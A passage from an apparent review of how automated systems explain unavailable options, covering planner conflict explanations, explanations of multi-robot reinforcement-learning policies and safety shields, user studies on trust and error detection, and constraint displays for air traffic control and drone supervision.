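A user's instructions can also make a task impossible. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to take meals from the kitchen to every patient and to stay out of public rooms, but the only way to one patient leads through a waiting room. Each instruction is reasonable, but the robot cannot follow both.

Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013), in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, developed a system that accepts instructions in natural language and gives feedback on those a robot cannot carry out. Their example is a hospital robot assistant. The user can question the robot to narrow down the cause of the failure and find instructions that work. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a related 2013 method, by Vasumathi Raman and Hadas Kress-Gazit, which finds the parts of a formal specification that make it impossible to build a controller for the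 robot.

This kind of explanation identifies instructions that the user gave and can change. The nurse could allow the robot into the waiting room at mealtimes, or take that one meal by hand. But the explanation may direct attention to the instructions when the fault lies elsewhere. If the robot's map wrongly marked a staff corridor as public, the nurse would still hear that two instructions clash.

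In hospitals, the reason may also be private. *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts* describes a system that generates pictures to explain why a robot's navigation failed when privacy is a concern. Li, Siva and colleagues tested it in a simulated medical setting. Their planner can prove that no path exists, whereas a search that stops early leaves doubt about whether there is one. How much to reveal is a separate decision, since a visitor may need to know that the robot can't enter a room but not what is happening to the patient inside.

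### Talking to a planner

Most users cannot write a restriction or a list of actions in a planner's language. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* describes a system in which several language-model agents suggest questions, match the user's words to one of six formal question types and put the answer into plain language. The planner computes which goals conflict and which ones the user would have to give up.

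In one example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so they clash. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the planner returns the match as the goal to give up, and the language model generates the reply, "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

To answer a why-not question, the software checks whether the missing goal conflicts with the goals the plan already achieves. If it finds no conflict, it reports that the user can add the goal without losing any of the others.

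The answers to "can" questions are riskier. The software assumes that the user wants to keep everything in the current plan, so its standard answer to "Can I cook dinner?" is no, even though the user could cook dinner by cancelling the match. Human planners gave similar answers when the researchers collected sample replies, but an operator could easily take such an answer to mean that the option is infeasible. Answering "Not unless you cancel the match" would avoid the misunderstanding.

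The researchers tested the system with 131 people who were not planning experts. Each had 15 minutes to choose among 19 family activities worth different numbers of points, with 224 clashes between them. Sixty-six people used the chat, and the other 65 picked questions from a fixed list and received answers from templates. The chat users found the explanations significantly more helpful, but their plans did not score significantly higher, averaging 20.8 points out of a possible 27 compared with 20.5 for the others.

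In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), but the other group showed no such link. The conversations may have helped those who used them most, or more motivated people may have both asked more questions and tried harder. Both groups had access to the same computed clashes, so the study compares two ways of delivering explanations and does not measure how much the explanations themselves helped.

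The researchers checked 100 of the chat questions by hand and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not measure whether the language model reported the planner's results accurately, which matters more to an operator. They also switched off the agent that lets users describe new goals, so that everyone would solve the same problem. Current models would probably interpret more of the questions correctly than the one used, GPT-4.1-mini. Better interpretation alone might not improve the plans, because people with the fixed list did about as well as people with the chat.

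### When the behaviour was learned

All these methods need a written list of actions, preconditions and effects. A robot trained by reinforcement learning may not have one. It learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and ends up with a policy that maps what it observes to what it does. If it never enters the kitchen, there may be no precondition to give as the reason.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) uses simulation to answer why-not questions about teams of robots that each follow their own policy and see only the squares near them. The software runs the team many times and records which robots completed which tasks, and in what order where that is known. If a user asks why robots 2 and 4 don't complete task C when only task A is done, the software compares that situation with the cases in which they did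 complete C. It then reduces the differences to the shortest logical formula and turns the formula into a sentence, such as "Task B may need to be completed."

The word "may" is there because the robots have no shared clock, so the records do not always show whether B came before or after C. This uncertainty can produce explanations that nobody could act on. For a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, explanations of when the robots do a task contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

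These answers describe what the robots tend to do, which may differ from what the task requires. If the robots always happen to do B before C, B will look like a condition for C even if they could do C without it. If they never do C in any simulated run, the software has no successful cases to compare with, so it cannot answer. Operators are perhaps most likely to ask about the actions that the robots never do.

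Boggess and colleagues tested the explanations with 21 people, who saw why one attempt had failed and then predicted what the robots would do in another situation. People predicted significantly better with the new explanations than with those from an older method designed for single robots, and they rated the new ones higher on all seven measures of quality. The older method doesn't account for how robots cooperate, so it was a weak baseline. The study also used only two why-not questions for each method.

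### Safety filters

Engineers can add explicit limits to a learned policy. A shield checks each action that the policy proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. An action mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Either one can provide a definite answer when someone asks why the policy did not take a particular action.

Suppose a robot has learned a policy for moving around a building, and a shield stops it from entering rooms with wet floors. When someone asks why it won't go into the kitchen, the software can test that action against the shield, even if the policy never proposed it. If the shield blocks the action, the explanation can cite the rule and the sensor reading; otherwise, the policy only ranked another action higher.

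Checking the shield directly is more reliable than searching a log of blocked actions. A policy trained with a shield may learn to stop proposing actions that the shield blocks, which would leave the log empty even though the rule still applies.

Some shields block an action because it would lead to a failure later, and these blocks are harder to explain. For example, a shield might keep a robot out of a dry kitchen because the trip would leave too little charge to return to the charger. "Battery at 30%" would puzzle a user who can see that 30% is enough to get there. The explanation has to describe the later failure: "The robot could reach the kitchen but could not get back to the charger."

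Suppose there is no shield, and the robot stays out of the kitchen because slipping reduced its reward during training. The software can force it into the kitchen in a hundred simulated runs and count how often it slips. This is the same idea as forcing an action into a plan. The count shows what would probably happen if the simulation is accurate, but not why the policy avoids the kitchen. The robot may have learned to avoid shiny floors, wet or dry, or it may have visited the kitchen too rarely to learn that going there is worthwhile.

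| What the user wants to know | With an explicit rule | With learned avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything forbid the action? | The filter gives a yes or no | No, but the policy rarely or never chooses it |
| What is the reason? | The rule and the data that triggered it | A pattern in past or simulated runs |
| What would change the answer? | The software can test new values against the rule | The software can try new situations in simulation |
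| Is the explanation right? | An engineer can compare it with the rule | An engineer can only test its predictions |

A filter can also combine an explicit rule with a learned estimate, for example by blocking any action for which a neural network predicts more than a 5% chance of slipping. The explanation can give the prediction and the limit, but explaining why the network predicts 8% again depends on something the system learned. Designers therefore have a reason to write limits that operators may need to challenge, such as a curfew or a fuel reserve, as rules with visible values instead of leaving a policy to learn them from penalties.

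## Laboratory experiments: do the reasons help?

Writing a limit as a visible rule lets operators challenge it, but they may still challenge the wrong limits or choose badly. Experiments can test this by showing reasons to some people and not to others. In the diversion case, a reason could help the captain understand the aid, trust it, pick a better airport, or notice that the aid has excluded Dunmore by mistake. Experiments need to measure these effects separately, because a reason can make people trust an aid more without helping them catch its errors.

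### Understanding

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) reports two experiments, with 53 and 158 participants. Participants saw examples of a system's decisions, with or without explanations, and then took a test of how well they understood the system. In the second experiment, accuracy was 80.0% with "why" explanations, 74.2% with "why not" explanations and 61.7% with none, so "why not" explanations raised accuracy about two-thirds as much as "why" explanations did.

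The researchers explain the difference by saying that people who read "why not" explanations failed to join two conditions that had to hold together. This could happen with the diversion aid too. Suppose it offers Dunmore only when the runway is dry and the crosswind is below 30 knots. A "why" explanation on a good day gives both conditions, while a "why not" explanation gives only the one that failed, such as the wet runway on Monday or the crosswind on Tuesday. A captain who reads the explanations from both days has all the facts but still has to work out that Dunmore needs a dry runway and a light wind on the same day. An explanation could avoid this by giving the whole rule before the part that failed.

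Lim, Dey and Avrahami also caution that their participants had no expectations of their own for the system to contradict. The participants therefore had no reason to ask "why not", and the experiment may underestimate how useful the answer is to a captain who knows Dunmore well.

### Trust and checking

In the same experiment, only the "why" explanations raised trust significantly above the level with no explanation. Designers often hope that explanations will increase trust, but the evidence that they do is mixed. More trust also isn't always better, because an operator should trust an aid only as much as is warranted.

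Winikoff (2026) compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent is a program that chooses actions based on its beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card on the way to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, one of which is that Ann, whose office also has coffee, is out. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the contrastive explanation needs only two parts: the agent has its own card, and it prefers to use it.

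The experiment used a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. After exclusions, Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17, and both differences were significant.

But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations can reduce trust.

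People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full explanations in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, a robot turned a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation covered only why it didn't toss the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Participants may never have thought of tossing it. A diversion aid could likewise compare Dunmore with an alternative its user had not considered.

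This study provides weaker evidence about understanding, because participants only rated their own. The contrastive group rated theirs significantly higher than the full-explanation group did in one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04). If explanations made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. Winikoff excluded 27 people whose answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed, which could have affected the trust results.

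Pilots took part in an experiment at NASA that is much closer to the diversion case. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground operators who had to find landing places for six aircraft at a time. A planner evaluated runways within 200 nautical miles of each aircraft and recommended one. Each pilot worked through six scenarios, two at each level of explanation:

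- The recommendation alone, with basic facts about the airport and runway.
- The recommendation and the probability of landing there on the first attempt.
- The recommendation, the probability and the reasons behind it.

Pilots' trust rose with each level, but they checked less. With the recommendation alone, they looked up the weather or the approach chart behind it in 62% to 65% of cases, compared with 28% to 44% at the two higher levels. The reasons seem to have contributed little to this drop, because pilots who saw the probability without the reasons checked about as seldom as those who saw both.

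Pilots had to ask about each of the other airports to find out why the planner rated it poorly. At the second level, the planner then showed that airport's probability, and at the third it also showed the reasons. Sadler and colleagues recorded how often pilots looked into other airports, either by asking the planner or by checking the weather there.

| | Recommendation alone | With probability | With probability and reasons |
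|---|---|---|---|
| Looked into other airports when the best option was low-risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Looked into other airports when the best option was high-risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Most pilots stopped looking for other airports when the planner gave a high chance of landing, but kept looking when it gave a chance of around 55%, even though nothing better was available. Sadler and colleagues infer that pilots accepted the planner's estimate of the risk but doubted that it had found the best airport. A short statement of why each alternative was worse might have made their search unnecessary, but the experiment did not test one. It also counted requests to the planner and weather checks together as searches, so the count can't show whether the reasons against any airport changed a pilot's mind.

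The paper's abstract reports that agreement with the planner also rose with the level of explanation, but the effect was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). Agreement was between 73% and 95% in every condition, which left little room for improvement. Even with the reasons, at least one pilot did not clearly understand how the planner worked. In an interview afterwards, this pilot suggested that it make decisions in effectively the same way it already did.

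The planner's recommendation was always the best available by its own calculations, so a pilot who checked less saved time and lost nothing. Checking less would be dangerous if the planner worked from an old weather report, but the experiment included no such cases.

### Better choices

The most direct tests of explanations for unavailable options come from planning tasks in which people cannot have everything they want. In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) gave conflict explanations to only half of their participants, whereas all participants in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* received them.

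Participants had 13 to 15 wishes, each worth a fixed number of points. They chose which wishes the plan had to satisfy, received a plan from the software, and then tried to improve on it for up to 30 minutes. A higher score earned a larger bonus. Half of the participants could ask why the plan did not satisfy a wish. For example, someone who asked why they could not go shopping before sports might learn that this would rule out taking a child to music school. If nothing prevented the plan from satisfying the wish, they learned that they could add it. They could also ask why no plan satisfied all the wishes they had selected.

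Each task had 100 participants. The researchers avoided conflicts between just two wishes where they could, because people spot those easily without help.

| Task | Minimal conflicts among the wishes | Advantage for people who could ask |
|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Deliveries by truck | 37 | Significant from 15 minutes onwards |
| A rover on Mars | 102 | Not significant |

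Explanations helped least in the task with the most conflicts. Its mix of time and resource limits may have been too hard to learn in half an hour, even with answers to every question. People who had used the tool in an earlier task often did significantly better on the rover task than newcomers. Among these returning participants, those with explanations scored higher than those without, but the difference was not significant.

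Eifler and colleagues excluded people who could ask questions but never did, a quarter of first-time users in that group. This may have favoured the explanations. The other group could not ask questions, so equally passive people could stay in it. Some of the advantage may therefore come from comparing more active people with a mix of active and passive ones. Keeping everyone would be a safer comparison, since an aid's real users will also include people who never ask.

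People rated the explanations' helpfulness at about 6 out of 7 in all three tasks, including the one where the explanations had no significant benefit. A designer who relied on such ratings would have concluded that the explanations worked equally well in all three.

Participants without explanations also described what they would have liked to know. About 16% of the answers concerned conflicts between wishes, and 14% concerned the rules of the task, such as whether a truck could "go back the same way it came". A conflict explanation doesn't answer questions about the rules. From it, the parent learns that they must choose between shopping and music school, but not that the shop's opening hours are the obstacle.

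An earlier pilot study suggests that people most want an explanation when no plan can satisfy their wishes. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, tested six planning researchers, three of whom could ask questions. All three reached 9 points, while the others averaged 7.3, though one of them gave up halfway. The groups are far too small to show whether asking questions helped. Almost everyone began by choosing a set of wishes that no plan could satisfy. Most participants complained that they could not ask why their selection was impossible, because that version of the tool could explain only an existing plan.

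### Following wrong advice

Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* measured this by counting how often people followed correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice came from an AI system that combined several kinds of data. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with explanations written by a language model.

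| | Followed correct advice | Rejected or corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Combined data, no explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Combined data, with explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| LSAT, no explanation | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT, with explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With combined data, explanations made people follow correct advice more often. People also rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but that could be chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because the effect on following advice did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice. People may just have become slightly more willing to agree with advice in general.

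In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions followed the correct ones more often than the wrong ones. Adding explanations from a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

In the LSAT experiment, by contrast, people did better with explanations. Judging by the accuracy figures, the AI was right on about 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. Those who also saw the language model's explanations got 72.5% right, more than the AI, but still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

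A likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything the reader needs to check an explanation. When an explanation refers to something the reader can't see, they can only decide whether to believe it. A study by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026), is consistent with this. Explanations from a language model increased people's reliance on it, while links to sources helped them reject wrong answers. For Dunmore, the captain would have to take "unsafe crosswind" on trust, but could check "crosswind 34 knots, limit 30, reported at 18:00" against the latest weather report.

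The same research found that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. This makes it riskier to show the age of a forecast only after a second tap.

An experiment with a cooking game gives some evidence that a reason people can check helps them catch errors. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) asked 105 people, in seven groups of 15, to prepare restaurant meals by set times. Most groups received advice on what to do next. In three groups, about 15% of the advice was wrong. The software replaced the correct step with one from a later meal so that the errors would not be obvious.

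One of those three groups saw only the advice, such as "Chop the tomato." Another also saw every meal that could use the result, as in "for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal." The third saw the advice and just the meal that the step was for, as in "for the salad meal." Players could check that meal against the list of delivery times and notice if another meal was due first.

All three groups followed correct advice about equally often. People who saw the single meal avoided more of the wrong advice in both games, and significantly more than each of the other groups in one game. The longer explanations did not help, perhaps because the meal that is out of turn is harder to spot in a list of three. In a final game without advice, the single-meal group also delivered their orders with the least delay. This fits the Dubai accident, where the reason for the block would have been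 most useful in training.

The participants were small groups of novices, and the researchers had warned them that the advice could be wrong. A pilot who has used a reliable aid for years may be less alert to errors.

### When the right option is missing

In all of these tests of wrong advice, people could see the suggestion they needed to reject. But when an aid wrongly excludes an airport, the captain has to notice that it is missing or doubt a statement that it is unavailable. Experiments that remove options have mostly measured things other than whether people catch such errors.

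In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, 1,600 people fought a simulated forest fire by choosing which burning square to put out. The system faded the squares they could not choose, and the paper does not mention any reasons being given for individual squares. With the best setting, players lost about 30% fewer squares than people who could choose freely, and did slightly better than the AI playing alone. People can therefore benefit from unexplained restrictions, at least when the AI is much better at the task than they are. But these results are averages, so in some games the system may have blocked the best square when the player would have chosen it.

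*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the term "counterfactual harm" for cases in which a person fails with the system's restricted choices but would have succeeded alone. Data from two experiments in which people classified items showed a trade-off between average accuracy and how often this harm occurs. Most people may do better overall while some fail only because the right answer was not on their list.

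*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) used grayed-out actions much like a grayed-out Dunmore. Its 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone and had up to seven seconds to save it in each of ten emergencies. Everyone saw six actions but could select all six, four, two or only one, depending on their group. People with a single selectable action decided faster and more accurately. They also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and both differences grew over the session. Having two selectable actions was enough to avoid most of this loss of autonomy and meaning.

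Accuracy rose because participants could always select the one successful action in the nine rounds that counted. Faas and colleagues designed the study this way so that participants would not lose trust in the system. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, so no option was right. The study therefore shows how people feel about correct exclusions without stated reasons, but not whether they would notice a wrong exclusion or whether a reason would have made them feel less restricted.

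*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) comes closer to a suitable test. In its experiment, 2,751 people labelled images by choosing from a shortened list. One version allowed only the labels on the list, and another added "Other" for people who thought the right label was missing. Counting how often people chose "Other" when the right label was missing would measure how well they caught wrong exclusions. But the list gave no reasons for excluding labels, so testing whether reasons help would require another version that included them.

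No published experiment appears to have compared how often people catch a false "not possible" with how often they catch a false recommendation. The false "not possible" is probably harder to catch. A captain who follows a bad recommendation may see the fuel falling too fast and realise something is wrong, but one who accepts a false exclusion lands safely at Corran and never learns that Dunmore was usable. The aid's designers may not learn of it either, because there is no incident to report.

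Experience could have the opposite effect. A captain who knows Dunmore well may be more suspicious when it is missing from the list than when an unfamiliar airport is at the top. A stated reason could support that suspicion if it reveals an old weather report, or reduce it if it sounds authoritative. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that both can happen.

A direct test would give pilots an aid that sometimes recommends an unusable airport and sometimes excludes a usable one, and would show reasons to half of the pilots. Researchers would also have to count how often pilots challenge correct exclusions, because a pilot who questioned everything would catch every error but waste a lot of time. The test would need many pilots. If reasons raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 55%, detecting that difference reliably would take, by a standard calculation, about 170 independent decisions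 with reasons and 170 without, for each type of error. An experiment the size of NASA's, with 12 pilots and 36 aircraft each, would produce only about 16 with reasons and 16 without for each type of error if the aid were wrong 15% of the time.

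## Displays that show the limits of action: simulator studies

Operators have to stop to read a written reason, and often have to ask for it first. The pilots in NASA's experiment, for example, had to ask about each alternative airport separately. A constraint display draws the boundary between possible and impossible actions, so the operator can see at once which options are unavailable and what rules them out. Researchers have tested such displays mainly in simulators, often with students rather than working controllers.

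### Drawing the constraints

The approach comes from ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced around 1990 for industrial processes such as nuclear power. Control rooms already displayed the necessary data, but operators had to work out how the readings were related. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays to show those relations. For example, a drawing that connects a tank's inflow, outflow and level can show that the tank is about to overflow, which an operator with separate gauges would have to calculate.

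van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, trace the word "ecological" to James Gibson, a psychologist who studied how people steer by what they see. Gibson described drivers as steering within a "field of safe travel". Drivers can see this field on the road ahead, but a pilot in cloud cannot, so a display has to draw it. On the diversion aid's map, it could be a line around everywhere the jet can reach with its fuel.

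Designers start by analysing the system instead of the operator's current tasks. They list its purposes, its parts and the physical laws that govern it, and work out how each depends on the others. They then look for a picture that shows these relations. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), a blog post by a contributor to the approach, stresses that "ecological interface" refers to this process, not a particular style of display.

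### How one aircraft closes a heading

Researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands applied the approach to air traffic control with the solution space diagram. When a controller selects an aircraft on the radar screen, a ring appears around it. Each point in the ring stands for a heading, given by its direction from the centre, and a speed, given by its distance from the centre. The ring's inner and outer edges mark the aircraft's minimum and maximum speeds, and a line from the centre shows its current heading and speed.

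The display shades a triangular region of the ring for each nearby aircraft. If the end of the line lies in a shaded region, the two aircraft will pass too close together unless one of them changes heading or speed. The controller can choose any unshaded point instead.

*Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) shows how to construct these regions for aircraft that must stay 5 nautical miles apart. Suppose there is no wind and aircraft A is flying north at 400 knots. Aircraft B is at the same altitude, 30 miles north and 30 miles east of A, flying west at 400 knots.

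1. **Find the relative velocity.** Subtracting B's velocity from A's shows how A moves as seen from B. The result is 400 knots north and 400 knots east, so A is heading northeast, straight at B.
2. **Find the directions that bring A too close.** B is 42.4 miles away. The circle of 5 miles around it therefore extends arcsin(5/42.4) = 6.8° to either side of northeast. Any relative velocity inside this wedge leads to a conflict.
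3. **Convert the wedge to A's own velocity.** Adding B's velocity to every point moves the wedge so that the controller can read it as headings and speeds for A.

van Paassen and colleagues call the third step their breakthrough, because few pilots think in relative velocities. They later found that robotics researchers had made similar analyses, and that a naval instrument dating from 1892 had used the same principles to plan ships' manoeuvres.

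Because A and B fly at the same speed, each degree that A turns changes its direction of travel relative to B by only half a degree. B therefore blocks every heading within about 13.5° of north. To avoid B by changing speed alone, A would have to slow below 315 knots or accelerate beyond 508. If A can fly only between 350 and 450 knots, it has to turn. But slowing to 350 knots would reduce the necessary right turn from 14° to 7°, and the controller can see this trade-off in the shape of the shaded region.

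Another aircraft, C, is 50 miles from A, 10° to the right of north, and flying south at 400 knots. It makes headings from about 9° to 31° unavailable to A.

| A's new heading at 400 knots | Closest distance to B | Closest distance to C | What closes the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345° | 5.5 miles | 15.0 miles | Nothing |
| 000° (current) | 0 miles | 8.7 miles | B |
| 010° | 3.7 miles | 4.4 miles | B and C |
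| 020° | 7.4 miles | 0 miles | C |
| 035° | 12.8 miles | 6.5 miles | Nothing |

To see why A cannot turn to 020°, a controller has to match the shaded region at that heading to C. Each region widens roughly towards the aircraft that causes it, and nearer aircraft have wider regions. An imaginary line from A to the region's tip gives the other aircraft's heading and speed. At 010° the regions for B and C overlap, so the controller can see that moving C would not be enough. A solver that reported a single minimal infeasible subset would name only B or only C.

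The calculation assumes that A turns instantly. An early version of the display for pilots made the same assumption, so a pilot who chose a heading just outside a shaded region could still end up too close to the other aircraft. Later versions allow for the time a normal turn takes.

### Faulty data and faulty advice

A constraint display can also draw the boundary in the wrong place. The diagram uses the positions that aircraft broadcast. Borst and colleagues cite field studies that found errors of up to 7.5 miles in these positions. Suppose B's reported position is 7.5 miles behind its real one. The diagram would show headings from about 1° to 25° as closed, and A's current heading would look safe even though the two aircraft were on a collision course.

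The controller might notice, because the radar still shows B's true position and the shaded region would point about 6° to the right of it. According to Borst and colleagues, the mismatch is too small to see when the aircraft are more than about 50 miles apart. It is also harder to spot when many regions overlap. The researchers therefore linked the diagram to the radar screen. Clicking a region highlights the aircraft that causes it, and pointing at an aircraft highlights its region.

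Sixteen students and staff at TU Delft took part in the test of the links. They knew the diagram but had never worked as controllers. The automation advised on how to resolve conflicts and when to send aircraft to their exit points. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice before the automation carried it out. Everyone had the diagram, and half also had the links. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft's reported position lagged by 7.5 miles, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong.

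In complex traffic, people with the links were significantly better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining what was wrong with its data, but they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. Acceptance was a poor measure of whether participants had noticed the error, because they could steer an aircraft only after the automation had given advice about it, and many used the "accept" button to get control. Ten of the 16, including most of those with the links, tried to take over as much of the traffic as they could.

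Borst and colleagues see a dilemma in displays that reveal every workable action, because they make an operator more likely to disagree with the action the automation recommends. People with the links gave 39 commands that changed only an aircraft's speed, compared with 24 from the others, perhaps because the links let them see more ways to resolve a conflict. Disagreement is a problem if the designer wants operators to comply, but less so if the operator is supposed to make the decision. Making the decision does take effort, though, and the two groups together gave 349 commands when 256 would have been enough.

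Everyone in the experiment had the diagram, so it tested only the effect of the links. Research on power plants gives some further support for showing how data fit together. Borst and colleagues cite a study by Catherine Burns in which people diagnosed faults fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display, although they detected the faults fastest with a less integrated one.

The links did not significantly change workload, but the diagram itself may reduce it. Paassen (2010) describes an experiment in which people merged aircraft into a single route at two traffic densities. The diagram reduced their workload, particularly in dense traffic. This is plausible because the diagram replaces geometry that controllers would otherwise do in their heads, and they would have more of it to do when more aircraft are nearby.

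### Supervising automated drones

TU Delft's recent work applies similar ideas to drones near airports, where software plans the routes and a person supervises. In *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, Zou (2025) tested a display based on the airspace around Rotterdam The Hague Airport. Sixteen staff and students with relevant backgrounds had to keep delivery drones at least 1 km from crewed aircraft without delaying the drones too much. Each completed eight five-minute scenarios, and in half of them the software failed to find a safe new route for one drone.

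Participants could switch on eight kinds of information. Three of them bear on why a route is unavailable:

- A cross marks where a drone will pass closest to a crewed aircraft, and turns red if the distance is less than 1 km.
- An outline shows how far the drone can stray from its route and still reach its destination, given its battery and the wind.
- Dots and lines show the routes that the software has already explored.

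Participants used the crosses for the drones' planned routes most. When the software failed, they used the outline and the explored routes significantly more. This fits a survey of air traffic controllers and drone experts in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026). Respondents mostly wanted to know about the situation and the planned actions in normal operation, and more about the software's inner workings when it failed.

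The explored routes could also suggest a remedy. One of the two planning programs tried random points and connected them into a branching tree. In one failure, no branch to the left had got past an aircraft's path because of a headwind, which suggested trying the right. One participant said this program "gave me more intuition on where to look for feasible solutions". In the hardest scenario, people reported a significantly lower workload with it than with the other program, which searched a grid.

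In the simpler failure scenario, 15 of the 16 participants resolved the problem with each program. In the complex one, 11 did so with the grid program and 12 with the random one. As with the emergency landing planner, the software could fail to find a route even when one existed.

Some participants in the complex scenario took control of a drone, handed it back hoping the software would now find a route, and took control again when it did not. They could not tell whether the obstacle had gone. Zou suggests that the software should keep checking for a route and notify the operator when it finds one. The operator would then know when the option is available again, which is part of the full answer but is missing from a picture of the current limits.

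Participants judged the display acceptable in 90.6% of runs. Everyone had access to all eight kinds of information, so the experiment shows which kinds people chose to use but not how much the information improved their decisions.

### Pictures and words

A constraint display shows the closed options and their causes in the same picture, so designers don't have to choose between hiding an option, graying it out and adding a reason. The solution space diagram also shows how much has to change and where the nearest open option lies. In words, the same information would take a sentence for every heading and speed, and would be out of date within seconds. The diagram therefore suits decisions about continuous quantities when there is little time to read.

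These displays benefit from having only two variables, heading and speed, which fit on a flat screen. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that decisions with more variables need several views, or an animation that lets the operator try out changes. One of their displays shades the places where a controller could add a waypoint to an aircraft's route without making the aircraft late. To see the effect of flying at a different speed, the controller has to change the speed and watch the shading move. A satellite schedule has many more variables, so it would be hard to show on a display that an order is unavailable because two satellites lack a downlink and a third lacks storage.

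Some combined constraints are easy to draw. For Dunmore, the aid could show a bar of possible speeds, shading those too slow to arrive before the curfew and those too fast to keep the fuel reserve. The two shaded parts would cover the whole bar, so the captain could see that no speed works. But the bar would not show that the wind forecast is three hours old or that the duty manager can delay the curfew. Those facts need words, which could appear when the captain taps a shaded part.

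A display can also make a rule look like a physical limit. Comans (2017), in *Visualizing Rules, Regulations, and Procedures in Ecological Information Systems*, found that existing cockpit displays mixed the two or showed only physical limits. A pilot must always avoid a tall building but can fly over a noise-sensitive area in an emergency. The 5-mile separation in the solution space diagram is also a rule, since two aircraft that pass 4.8 miles apart do not collide. Comans recommends drawing rules and physical limits differently so that pilots know which ones they can break if they have to.

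Two European research projects that Zou and Borst describe suggest that controllers do not always want an explanation, in pictures or in words. ARTIMATION offered controllers a proposed solution alone, with a map of the alternatives the software had explored, or with a step-by-step account. They preferred the solution alone because of time pressure, although they thought the explanations would be useful in training. MAHALO presented advice alone, with the solution space diagram, or with the diagram and a written explanation. Controllers accepted advice more readily when it matched their own way of working than when it came with more explanation. These preferences do not show which version would best help controllers catch an error.

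Constraint displays also need training, whereas a sentence such as "the airport is shut" does not. Borst and colleagues caution that the displays are not intuitive by default, and chose participants who already knew how the diagram worked.

### Working closer to the boundary

A common objection to these displays is that people who can see a boundary may work closer to it. In the example with aircraft B, without C, turning A right to 014° leaves 5.2 miles between A and B. On 013°, they pass 4.8 miles apart and break the separation rule. A controller who always picks the nearest open heading leaves almost no room for a gust of wind or a late turn.

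In *Ecological interface design*, Klomp, Borst and Mulder (2014) raised a similar concern about a display for planning aircraft routes. They developed a measure of how well a route would withstand disturbances and calculated it for pairs of aircraft on crossing paths. The measure captured information that the display lacked, so they suggested showing it to controllers. In the solution space diagram, designers could lightly shade the riskiest open headings instead of leaving all open headings equally clear.

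Comans accepts that showing physical limits can sometimes encourage pilots to fly close to them, and tested whether also showing the required safety margin would help. In the first experiment, 16 commercial pilots had to avoid terrain using a display of the physical limits, with and without the margin. They stayed further from the terrain when the display showed the margin. *Risk Perception in Ecological Information Systems* (2014) appears to report the same experiment, so it adds no independent support.

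When the terrain was easy to avoid, the pilots used the margin to keep their detours and fuel use small while staying above the minimum safe altitude. They still flew close to a limit, but a safer one. This is a good result if the margin is wide enough, and it makes the designer responsible for choosing the width.

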